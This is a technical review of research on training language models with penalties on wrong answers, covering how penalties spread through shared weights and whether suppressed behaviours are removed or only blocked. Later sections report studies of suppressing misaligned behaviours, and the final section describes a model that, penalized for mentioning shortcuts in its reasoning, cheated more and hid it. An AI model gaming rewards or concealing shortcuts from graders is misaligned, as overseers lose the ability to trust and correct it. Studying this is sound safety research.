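Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mainly with Qwen models, which are unusually good at mathematics. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated the comparison with a Qwen and a Llama model on mathematics and logic puzzles. They started from DAPO and ignored either the right or the wrong answers when computing updates. The table shows accuracy in percent on 500 MATH problems and SynLogic, a set of computer-generated puzzles.

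| Model and task | Untrained | Failures only | Successes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, puzzles | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

The result extends beyond Qwen, since Llama got most of its small gain in mathematics from failures alone. But on puzzles that the models could hardly ever solve, neither model learned anything from failures alone, while both learned a good deal from successes alone. The starting solve rate seems to matter more than the model family.

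Some researchers suspect that Qwen's unusual results come from test problems that leaked into its training data. Wu and colleagues found signs of this when they gave models the first 60 percent of a MATH problem's text. Qwen completed the rest word for word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Llama. But leakage can't be the whole explanation, because failures-only training also raised Llama's score from 60.4 to 67.2 percent on a set of puzzles with no sign of leakage.

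The way group-relative advantages are calculated may explain much of the difference on the puzzles. When the baseline is the solve rate *p*, a wrong answer has an advantage of −*p* and a right one has 1 − *p*. The average update is *p*∇*p* when training uses only the wrong answers and (1 − *p*)∇*p* when it uses only the right ones. At a solve rate of 2 percent, the update from right answers is 49 times as large. DAPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges both updates by the same factor. Wu and colleagues appear to have kept these advantages when they removed the right or the wrong answers. If so, failures-only training had almost no signal on the puzzles.

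Zhu and colleagues used no baseline, so their updates don't shrink in this way, but on hard prompts the useful change is easily lost in noise. If a right token has a probability of 0.001, its logit rises by only about 0.001 per sample on average, while each penalty can move the logits of wrong tokens by almost 1.

Tang and colleagues also found that training on failures alone was not enough. They trained three Qwen-based models for 300 steps. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on only successes or only failures helped, but less than training on both. On a model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's answers, either one alone made performance worse. On Qwen3-8B-Base, failures-only training made no steady progress, and the model ended up producing garbled text. With successes only, the same model learned to guess answers without reasoning step by step, and its reward dropped sharply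 before recovering.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best weighting they tested gave successes half the weight of failures, a milder preference for failures than Zhu and colleagues' success weight of 0.1. They then built a method that gives extra weight to likely tokens in wrong answers and unlikely tokens in right ones, and reduces this extra weight as training proceeds. Its average score across five benchmarks was 3.3 to 4.6 points higher than DAPO's, depending on the model.

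Training on successes alone can also fail. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), rejection sampling slightly improved factual recall in Qwen and OLMo, another open model, but was brittle on Llama. Reinforcement learning from both successes and failures brought large, lasting gains on all three.

These results weaken a broader claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026). The paper uses Zhu and colleagues' result to argue that telling a model what to avoid is inherently more efficient than telling it what to prefer, because removing errors increasingly concentrates probability on correct responses. That is plausible for a model whose likely alternatives are mostly correct, but for the models that solved about 1 percent of the logic puzzles, the most likely alternative to an error was usually another error.

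### When only errors can be verified

Failures-only training is useful when a checker can identify failures but not successes. A program that fails a test is certainly faulty, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found that among Qwen3-4B's programs that passed the public tests, 21 percent were wrong on one programming benchmark and 65 percent on another. When the model checked its own answers to olympiad problems, 96 percent of the answers it rejected were wrong, but so were 46 percent of those it accepted.

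Their method, NOPO, penalizes answers that fail the check and gives no direct reward to those that pass. It scales each penalty by two factors. The first is

2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β)

where ρ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the starting model, and β is a positive constant. This factor is 1 at the start and shrinks toward 0 as the answer becomes rarer, so the method doesn't keep pushing down an answer it has already suppressed. The second factor is the share of answers in the group that passed. If none passed, the penalty is zero, because the group contains no sign of a better alternative.

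The table shows results in percent for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests, a set of programming problems. Training used only the public tests.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

GRPO was far better with one try, even though it rewarded some faulty programs, and NOPO was far better with many. Averaged over five benchmarks, pass@16 was 52.9 percent for NOPO and 48.9 percent for GRPO. Xu and colleagues say that NOPO solves problems the untrained model cannot solve even with hundreds of attempts. The evidence shows that rare solutions became more common, but it doesn't show that the untrained model could never find them, because a problem it solves once in 10,000 tries would usually go unsolved in 512.

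NOPO also only partly avoids the problem of faulty programs that pass. Its second factor equals the size of the advantage a failed answer gets when the group mean is subtracted. At the start of training, NOPO's update is therefore the part of GRPO's update that comes from failed answers, without the division by the standard deviation. On average, that part raises the chance of passing the check, whether the passing programs are right or wrong. NOPO also has fewer failed answers to learn from when a checker misses most errors. When models checked their own olympiad answers, they caught only 9 to 13 percent of the wrong ones, and GRPO slightly outscored NOPO with the larger of the two models tested.

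### Which failures teach most

Several studies from 2026 found that mistakes close to a correct solution are the most useful. In one experiment, *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) kept the same two right answers for each prompt and varied the wrong answers added to them. Wrong answers with mostly valid reasoning and one local error raised average accuracy by 2.0 points and pass@32 by 3.9. Wrong answers with clearly invalid reasoning lowered them by 0.5 and 4.0 points.

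When wrong solutions are added to training, their reasoning has to lead to the mistake. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) adds wrong answers to groups of sampled answers that were all correct and so all got the same reward. Replacing the final answer of a correct solution restored a difference in reward but did not reliably help. This method penalizes sound reasoning for an error it did not cause. Asking the model to write a whole incorrect solution worked best for both model sizes tested.

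Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a separate model to produce convincing mistakes. They rewarded it for wrong final answers with good formatting and reasoning that other models rated highly. They then took models already trained with reinforcement learning, paired the mistakes with correct answers from those models, and trained the models to prefer the correct answers. This raised the average score of all three models, two Qwen and one Llama, with a gain of about 2 points for the larger Qwen model. None of the other ways of using wrong answers that they tested improved all three. Because every mistake was paired with a correct answer, the experiment doesn't show that convincing mistakes would work as well alone.

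*Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) instead argues for larger penalties on wrong answers that have become more likely during training. It identifies them by comparing each wrong answer's current probability with its probability under a reference model.

Near-correct answers are also the riskiest to penalize, because they share most of their steps with correct ones. *ResRL* (2026) warns that penalties can damage features common to right and wrong answers, and it tries to limit each penalty to features specific to the wrong answer. The three-token calculation leaves out this risk because it treats every logit as separately adjustable. In a real network, penalizing one answer can also make a correct one less likely.

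## How penalizing one answer affects others through shared weights

Before each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector *h*. The output layer is a matrix *W* with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the inner product of its row with *h*. The inner product ⟨u, v⟩ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. It is positive if the vectors point in similar directions, zero if they are perpendicular and negative if they point in opposing directions. Every answer uses the same *W*, so changing it after one answer also changes the logits in any other answer with similar hidden vectors.

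### When a penalty spreads

Suppose the policy samples token *y* in a context with hidden vector *h* and gets advantage *A*. A plain gradient step changes the output layer by

ΔW = αA (e_y − π) hᵀ

where π is the list of token probabilities and e_y is a list with 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the rest. Now take another context, with hidden vector h′ and probabilities π′, in which a correct answer continues with token y′. For a small step, the log-probability of y′ changes by about

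αA ⟨e_y′ − π′, e_y − π⟩ ⟨h′, h⟩

If *A* is negative, y′ loses probability whenever the two inner products have the same sign. For similar contexts, ⟨h′, h⟩ is usually positive, so the result then depends on the other product, which is positive if the two tokens are the same and usually negative if they are rivals. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* similarly describes the influence of one training example on another as the similarity of the examples combined with the strength of the update.

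For example, suppose a right and a wrong answer reach similar contexts, with ⟨h′, h⟩ = 0.9, and each context allows two tokens, each with probability 0.5. If αA is −0.1 and both answers chose the same token, the penalty on the wrong answer lowers that token's log-probability in the right answer by 0.045. If they chose different tokens, the log-probability of the right answer's token rises by 0.045. Penalizing the token where the wrong answer makes its mistake therefore helps the right answer, but penalizing the correct steps that came earlier hurts it. The effect is much weaker where the policy is confident. If the shared token has a probability of 0.9 in both contexts, its log-probability falls by only 0.002.

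Right answers in the group also get positive updates, which offset some of the harm. If S₊ and S₋ are again the averages of ∇log π over right and wrong answers, this time within one group, Bay and Yearick's formula implies that a small step changes the average log-probability of the right answers by a positive constant times

‖S₊‖² − ⟨S₊, S₋⟩

The right answers lose probability on average if ⟨S₊, S₋⟩ exceeds ‖S₊‖². In a very large group of fresh samples this can't happen, because S₊ and S₋ then point in opposite directions. In a group of eight, it can happen if a few wrong answers share most of their steps with the right ones. Large optimizer steps, old samples and updates for other prompts can also lower the probability of right answers.

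### Correct answers that gain little or lose probability

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this spillover in GRPO. They call it "lazy likelihood displacement" when a correct answer's probability falls or barely rises after training.

The researchers tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled eight answers to each mathematics question and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each of these questions, they made a single GRPO update to the original model and measured the average change in the log-probability of the right answers. They then repeated the update with all negative advantages set to zero.

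GRPO made the right answers to many questions less likely in one model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In the other two models, many right answers became only slightly more likely. Removing the penalties often made the gains several times larger. For some questions, though, the right answers gained more with the penalties than without, as the inner products allow.

Right answers gained the least probability when the wrong answers were nearly correct. In one case, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. It listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of its list of odd numbers, so it answered 8 instead of 9. In another case, it found the right answer several times but kept checking its work until it reached its length limit. GRPO penalized all the correct steps in these answers.

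Deng and colleagues scored each question using inner products like those above. Of the 10 questions with the highest scores, 5 or 6, depending on the model, were also among the 10 whose right answers gained least. About two would overlap by chance. Their proof assumes that each hidden vector can be adjusted separately, so it covers sharing through the output layer but not through earlier layers.

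Their remedy uses a similar method to score each token in a wrong answer, estimating how much penalizing that token would hurt the group's right answers. If the score exceeds a threshold, the method multiplies the token's penalty by 2|0.5 − p|, where *p* is the share of right answers in the group. If half the answers are right, these tokens get no penalty. High-scoring tokens in the primes example included "odd," "prime" and "intersection." Computing the scores added about 4 percent to training time.

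Across five training runs with models of up to 3 billion parameters, the remedy raised average scores on five benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.4 points over GRPO. Both the gains and the tests are small. For the largest model, the entire 2.4-point gain comes from five more correct answers on one 40-question benchmark.

Removing all negative updates lowered one model's average accuracy from 41.1 percent with GRPO to 39.8 percent, and weakening the penalties on every token gave 40.0 percent. Weakening them selectively gave 41.9 percent. A right answer can lose some probability while the total probability of all right answers rises, so preventing displacement does not necessarily improve accuracy.

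### Search agents that collapse

The same problem may be more serious for agents that use tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions with a search engine. Under GRPO, all four models collapsed within 300 steps, and their reward fell to zero.

In the run the researchers examined most closely, the probability of correct answers stayed flat at first while the reward rose. It declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward kept rising. Then the probability dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large and the reward fell. When they tested single updates between steps 120 and 140, correct answers lost probability on more than half of the questions. Entropy also rose, but this is hardly separate evidence, since a policy's entropy over whole answers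 is the negative of the average log-probability of its newly sampled answers.

The agents' wrong answers increasingly resembled their right ones. By step 140, about 60 percent of wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer's search, and GRPO penalized that search along with the later mistake. Search results also contain text the model would not have written, which makes it less sure of what to write next. As in the two-token example, low confidence makes the spillover larger. Deng and colleagues describe a "death spiral" in which a drop in probability lowers confidence, which makes probability drop further.

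The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty whenever one of the agent's actions becomes less likely than under the previous policy. The penalty applies only to tokens that lost probability in answers with advantages of zero or above. The table shows average accuracy in percent on seven question-answering benchmarks. The PPO and GRPO scores come from an earlier project, Search-R1, and the GRPO scores are from its best checkpoints before collapse.

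| Model | PPO | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, base | 30.3 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| 3 billion, instruction-tuned | 32.5 | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| 7 billion, base | 43.1 | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| 7 billion, instruction-tuned | 38.5 | 39.6 | 48.3 |

LLDS prevented collapse in all four models. At a twentieth of its usual weight, it only delayed collapse from about step 200 to step 220.

Displacement clearly came before the collapse, but the evidence that it caused the collapse is weaker. LLDS also protects answers from groups in which every answer was wrong, since their advantages are zero. It therefore partly limits policy changes in general, which might stabilize training whatever the cause of the instability.

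### What happens when failures get more weight

Spillover between answers also affects where in the network training makes its changes. *Don't Let Gains FADE*, by researchers at Meta and two French institutions, examines this by training models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems. The researchers used GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and divided the advantages of wrong answers by a constant δ. At a solve rate of *p*, a right answer has an advantage of 1 − p and a wrong one −p/δ. Failures therefore get extra weight when δ is below 1, and successes dominate when δ is above 1.

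For a single prompt, changing δ is the same as changing the baseline and the step size. At a solve rate of 50 percent, setting δ to 0.5 is equivalent to using a baseline of 2/3 and a step 1.5 times as large, and setting it to 2 is equivalent to using a baseline of 1/3 and a step 0.75 times as large. The effects of δ must therefore come from noise, slightly old samples or the relative weight of different prompts.

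The researchers found that entropy collapsed when δ was above 1 and stayed high when it was below 1. (One figure caption reverses the sign.) They explain this with a formula for the change in entropy *H* after one update:

ΔH ≈ α[(m_S − m_F)H − Cov(A, log π)]

The total weight is m_S = p(1 − p) on right answers and m_F = p(1 − p)/δ on wrong ones. The covariance is positive when answers the policy already favors tend to have higher advantages. Training then makes likely answers even likelier, which lowers entropy, and this happens at any δ. The other term, the drift, is zero at δ = 1. It reportedly speeds up entropy collapse when successes dominate and slows it when failures dominate.

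The printed formula implies the opposite. When successes dominate, m_S − m_F is positive, so the drift would raise entropy. The term probably should not be there, because it comes from the average advantage, and by Williams's argument, adding a constant to every advantage leaves the average update unchanged. The measured pattern better fits Chung and colleagues' finding that low baselines commit a policy to whatever it samples.

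Giving failures more weight also changed the structure of the weight update. The researchers measured how much of the change in the output layer's weights during reinforcement learning was "rank one," meaning the product of two vectors, like the single-token update ΔW above. A rank-one change raises and lowers the same tokens in the same proportions in every context, and only its strength and overall sign vary.

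After 500 steps, the change in the output layer was mostly rank one with every method. With longer training, the rank-one share fell somewhat under ordinary GRPO, and fell less or not at all when failures were given extra weight. The middle column of the table shows this share, and the last column shows how much of the whole network's change was in the output layer.

| Model and training | Rank-one share | Output layer's share |
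|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, δ = 0.3 | about 78% | about 97% |
| 7 billion, δ = 0.5 | 96% | 88.5% |
| 7 billion, GRPO (δ = 1) | 62% | under 10% |
| 32 billion, δ = 0.8 | 45.6% | 4.0% |
| 32 billion, GRPO (δ = 1) | 2.2% | 0.7% |

The researchers attribute the narrow update to the variety of wrong answers. After they removed the main direction that hidden vectors share, what was left was two to four times as correlated among right answers as among wrong ones, though both correlations were tiny. When the algorithm adds up many penalties, the parts specific to each wrong answer mostly cancel, and the part they share remains. In runs with unequal weights, this shared part lowered the logits of more than 99.9 percent of the vocabulary, including Chinese, Russian and Arabic text. The few remaining tokens, which are useful for writing code, gained relative to the rest.

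With δ = 0.5, the smaller model learned quickly at first, but its reward later declined. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the model's pass@1 was 35.7 percent and its pass@100 was 60.5 percent, compared with 37.4 and 62.5 for GRPO. The researchers conclude that narrow updates reduce diversity and generalization to other subjects, but the evidence on generalization is mixed. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics test, the δ = 0.5 model had a higher pass@1 than GRPO (43.1 versus 37.9 percent) but a lower pass@100 (79.2 versus 81.4).

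FADE changes the weights during training. It starts with equal weights for successes and failures and extra weight on hard problems. As the solve rate rises, the emphasis on hard problems fades, and when entropy drops below a target, δ falls below 1. On LiveCodeBench, FADE raised the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 to 40.7 percent and its pass@100 to 68.2 percent. With the larger model, it beat GRPO by 1.1 points on pass@1 and 1.6 points on pass@100. Its pass@1 peaked 20,000 steps earlier than that of the best fixed weighting with the smaller model, and 2,000 steps earlier with the larger one.

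A narrow update is not always harmful. Raising FADE's entropy target from 0.5 to 1.3 applies the extra weight on failures sooner, and it increased the rank-one share from 54 to 91 percent. Of the three targets tested, 1.3 also gave the best pass@1 and pass@100 on the 2025 AIME.

### Output selection or earlier computation

These measurements suggest that heavy penalties mainly change which tokens the output layer favors and have less effect on the computation in earlier layers. An experiment on the smaller model supports this. Periodically resetting the last four layers toward their weights from before reinforcement learning removed most of the gains from training with δ = 0.5, although the same resets helped ordinary GRPO.

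But the last four layers do more than choose tokens, so the resets don't isolate output selection. The size of a weight change is also a poor measure of its effect. A small change in an early layer can alter the output of every later layer, while a large change in the output layer may only suppress Thai or Russian words that the model would rarely have used in a program.

Penalties don't always concentrate changes in the output layer. Ordinary GRPO also penalizes failures, yet less than a tenth of its change was in that layer. At 32 billion parameters, the output layer's share was only 4 percent even when failures were weighted more heavily, although δ was also milder in that run. To find out whether the computation behind a penalized behavior survives, researchers need to test whether the behavior can be restored.

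### Following features through training

Other researchers have looked at the network's activity instead of its weights. A sparse autoencoder breaks this activity into many features, a few of which are active at a time and which often correspond to recognizable concepts. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters through 13 checkpoints of GRPO training on mathematics. They trained one autoencoder per layer on activity from all stages of the training run, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout.

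Most of the change involved about ten features. The largest change in any feature's average activity was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, near the output. Features for arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps became more active, while features for objects and units in the problems became less active. Activity in a late layer includes the effects of changes in all earlier layers, so the larger change in layer 27 doesn't show that training mainly changed the late layers' weights.

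To test whether the strengthened features mattered, Du and colleagues added them to the untrained model's activity. The share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, slightly above the 17.5 percent from training. Accuracy regardless of formatting changed only modestly, so most of the early improvement came from presenting answers in the required form. In a longer run of 2,000 further steps, accuracy regardless of formatting rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, so the model's reasoning also seems to have improved.

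Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, found a different pattern in small models that learned tic-tac-toe with GRPO. In a middle layer of the best model, the stage of the game became much more prominent in the internal activity, while whose turn it was became less prominent. Strategic concepts, such as having to block the opponent, stayed weak. They conclude that training changed which concepts dominated without adding or removing information about them. They measured prominence on a map that compresses the activity into a few dimensions and can distort distances, so the exact sizes of the changes mean little.

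They also found that information in the network need not affect behavior. A simple classifier could use the network's internal activity to perfectly separate boards that can occur in a real game from those that cannot, but the policy played ordinary moves on both.

Neither study's main analysis separates the effects of positive and negative updates. A feature may have become less active because penalties suppressed it or because rewards strengthened competing features. *Don't Let Gains FADE* varies the balance between successes and failures, but it mostly measures weights instead of features. To test this directly, researchers could train one copy of a model only on successes and another only on failures, as Zhu and colleagues did, and then compare the copies' internal activity using one shared set of features.

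## Whether penalized behavior is removed or only blocked

Suppose a coding model sometimes passes a test by writing the expected output directly into its program, and its developers penalize this until they no longer see it. The penalty may have removed the computation that produced the behavior. It may instead have gated the behavior, meaning that the computation remains but the network blocks it in some or all contexts. Or the model may still cheat in a way the penalty doesn't catch.

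In all three cases, the developers' own tests show almost no cheating. One way to check whether the old behavior was removed is to train the model briefly on examples of it. If the model picks the behavior up faster than a model that never had it, some of what produced it has probably survived. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a model so that it stopped producing a secret it had memorized. A single training step on the secret brought it back, and a classifier could read the secret from the model's internal activity the whole time. Fast relearning is weak evidence without a comparison to a model that never had the secret, though, because a short secret may be easy to learn from scratch.

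A behavior can also return through a different mechanism. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes an edit that cut several models' average refusal rate from 90 to 6 percent. Fine-tuning on a dataset with about 0.1 percent refusals raised the rate to 61 percent without reversing the edit, while training on human feedback left it at 7 percent.

Researchers can also amplify the features inside the network that used to drive the behavior, or change the context, for example by switching to a new language or giving the model the start of a penalized answer to continue. If the behavior returns, as an animal's extinguished response can in a new setting, it was only blocked. If it doesn't, the researchers may not have found the right context.

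### Why the penalty fades

Reward depends only on what the policy does, so two networks with identical output probabilities have the same expected reward, even if one has lost a computation and the other still has it but blocks it. Maximizing expected reward therefore favors neither removal nor blocking.

The average update from the penalty also shrinks as the penalized behavior becomes rarer, as in the earlier example with "wedding" and "party." Suppose a policy chooses between a good answer with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0. If training takes many small steps, the bad answer's probability falls to about 1 in 2,000 when the step sizes add up to 1,000, and to about 1 in 2 million when they add up to a million.

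When the bad answer has a probability of 1 in 2,000, only about one in 250 groups of eight answers contains it. In the other groups, its logit doesn't change. Each sampled answer shifts the logits of unsampled answers in proportion to its own advantage, and these shifts cancel because the advantages in a group add up to zero. In a real network, updates for other answers can still affect the bad answer through shared weights, but it is penalized directly only in groups that contain it.

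Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the same limit with the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection. Let *s* score how strongly an output shows a trait, and let ω be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by

Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The covariance term, called selection, is positive when outputs with more of the trait gain probability. The other term, called transmission, measures changes in the score of the same output. It is zero for visible behavior, because whether a text contains an insult doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it. If no output shows the behavior, the covariance is also zero, so the update cannot change how often the behavior occurs.

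A feature's average activity can fall through selection, where the policy writes fewer texts that activate the feature, or through transmission, where the same text activates it less. Only transmission could amount to removal. Soubki and colleagues ruled out transmission when they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO. They tracked features in layer 12 and trained only later layers, so the layers that compute those features could not change. Features initially associated with high reward still generally became more active, and those associated with low reward generally became less active. A drop in a feature's average activity is therefore not evidence that the network has lost it.

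### What later training can still erase or revive

This argument concerns only what the reward favors. While the policy still samples a behavior, negative updates reach every trainable layer and may damage the computation that produces it before those updates fade. Updates for other tasks then keep changing the weights.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long unused knowledge lasts. They trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules (half, in the main experiment). The models soon almost stopped using the missing rules in the sequences they generated. But when a missing rule appeared in their input, they could still use it to predict what came next. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

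Luo and colleagues attribute the slow decline to noise in the updates, which moves the weights like a random walk. A random walk with steps half as long needs four times as many steps to cover the same distance. In their experiments, halving the learning rate likewise quadrupled the time until the ability declined, but only doubled the time needed to suppress the behavior. Weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks the weights, sped up the decline, while a pull toward the original weights delayed or prevented it.

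Later training can erase what a penalty leaves behind, but this may take a very long time. The experiment used supervised training, and the missing rules disappeared from the models' inputs as well as their outputs. But a chatbot penalized for writing insults still has to understand the insults that users write, which probably helps preserve the features it would use to write them. The KL penalty in many reinforcement learning recipes may also slow erasure by keeping the policy close to a reference model. If the reference model shows the unwanted behavior, the KL penalty pushes the policy back toward it.

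Later rewards can also revive a behavior, as long as the policy still samples it occasionally. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on four-option arithmetic questions with a suggested answer in each prompt, and rewarded only correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. It did not when they were right 10 percent of the time, or 25 percent, which is no better than chance. A developer who had suppressed this deference could therefore bring it back without rewarding it directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common.

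### Toxic features that survived training

An early test of the gating idea used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO is not a policy gradient, because the answers come from a fixed dataset and no reward is sampled. But it does share the negative term. Its update for a pair is proportional to

σ(−m) [∇log π(preferred) − ∇log π(rejected)]

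Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *m* measures how far training has shifted the policy toward the preferred answer. The rejected answers stay in the data even when the model would no longer write them, but their penalty fades because σ(−m) shrinks as *m* grows.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI language model, less toxic. They first located vectors in its weights that promote toxic words when the text activates them. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, training cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. Many tiny changes elsewhere in the weights shifted the model's internal activity so that it triggered these vectors less, and Lee and colleagues concluded that the model had learned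 to bypass them.

They then picked seven of these vectors and increased tenfold the weights that determine when they activate. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and the model was no worse at predicting text in general. The vectors could evidently still produce toxic text. But this edit overpowers the block instead of undoing it, so it doesn't show how the block works.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found the bypass account incomplete. They studied GPT-2 Medium and three larger models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each model before DPO, they set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average activity after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

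The rest came from small shifts spread across the network. After training, slightly more than half of all neurons contributed less to toxicity than before, and the others contributed more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether they promoted or opposed toxicity and whether their activity was positive or negative before training. Changing all four groups together reproduced between 85 and 121 percent of DPO's effect, depending on the model. These results revise the explanation of how DPO blocks toxic output, but they don't show that it removes the toxic features, since the weights through which neurons promote or oppose toxicity again barely changed.

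### How much further training restores

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well suppression lasts. They trained bad behaviors into models, suppressed them with several methods, and then trained the models further. One behavior was answering multiple-choice questions wrongly when the prompt hinted at a wrong answer. The other had no such clear trigger. After training on insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to all sorts of unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medication to someone who was bored.

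In the hint experiments, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to imitate 1,000 examples of honest reasoning that ignored the hint. GRPO rewarded the true answer with +1 and the hinted one with −1. A third method, gradient ascent, made the recorded bad answers less likely while training the model to keep answering normal questions. Gradient ascent worked poorly. GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, still switched to the hinted answer on 45 percent of the questions it had answered correctly without a hint. The smaller Qwen3-4B stopped following hints but answered fewer than 1 percent of hinted questions correctly.

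He and colleagues also proposed a GRPO variant called PEARL, based on an argument much like the structural one above. Once a policy's misbehavior is partly suppressed, nearly all its answers are good, so training almost never reaches the states in which misbehavior has begun. PEARL creates those states by cutting off recorded bad answers at random points and letting the current policy continue from there. It then compares the continuations with one another and applies updates only to them.

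The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-OSS-20B switched from a right answer to the hinted wrong one. The rate was 26.1% in the original model and 70.3% after it was trained to show the bad behavior. The last column shows results for training on reasoning examples unrelated to the hints.

| Suppression method | Before further training | 500 bad examples | 2,000 bad examples | 6,000 unrelated examples |
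|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9 | 7.5 | 35.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 9.4 | 36.3 | 12.4 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 4.1 |

Unrelated training roughly doubled all three rates, though they stayed well below the original model's. Results differed on Qwen3-4B, where SFT withstood 2,000 bad examples better than PEARL did. GRPO without an initial round of SFT didn't suppress the behavior at all, leaving the rate at 74.8 percent, probably because nearly every sampled answer followed the hint and there was little contrast within groups. Training on unrelated reasoning data then cut that rate to 5.2 percent, so further training can also suppress a behavior it doesn't target.

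For the behavior that appears without a trigger, the researchers used general safety data to suppress harmful answers, then trained the models on insecure code again. The next table gives the percentage of harmful answers. GRPO and PEARL both started with a short round of SFT.

| Model | Before further training | 2,000 code examples | 18,000 code examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5 | 13.3 | 26.5 |
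| SFT | 3.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| GRPO | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| PEARL | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

SFT and GRPO looked about equally successful at first, but SFT's suppression wore off much faster. Unrelated reasoning data did not bring this behavior back with any of the three methods.

The top row shows how quickly a model that had never had the behavior learned it. All three suppressed models learned it more slowly. If suppression had only put a thin block over an intact behavior, they should have learned it faster. But slow relearning doesn't prove removal, because suppression also trained the models to give good answers, and the new data had to overcome that training. A stronger block could produce the same numbers, and He and colleagues' criteria concern behavior, not internal computation.

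A comparison of GRPO and PEARL supports the idea that a lack of bad samples limits suppression. Both methods sampled 24 answers per prompt. GRPO started all 24 from the prompt, while PEARL started 8 from the prompt and 8 from each of two partly misaligned answers. After 18,000 code examples, the rate of harmful answers was 1.5 percent for GRPO and 0.12 percent for PEARL.

### When only the mention disappears

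A penalty can also leave the behavior in place and remove the sign that graders look for. Suppose honest attempts at a task earn an average reward of 0.4 and a shortcut always earns 1, but a grader subtracts 0.5 if the model's written reasoning mentions the shortcut. If the policy makes an honest attempt half the time, takes the shortcut openly 40 percent of the time and takes it silently 10 percent of the time, its average reward is 0.5. The advantages are then −0.1 for honesty, 0 for the open shortcut and +0.5 for the silent one, so training makes the model cheat more and hide its shortcuts.

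Google saw this pattern when it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. These measurements are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

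If the solution features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent ones rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from about 89 to 80. The 61 percent drop therefore greatly overstates the decline in open cheating. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

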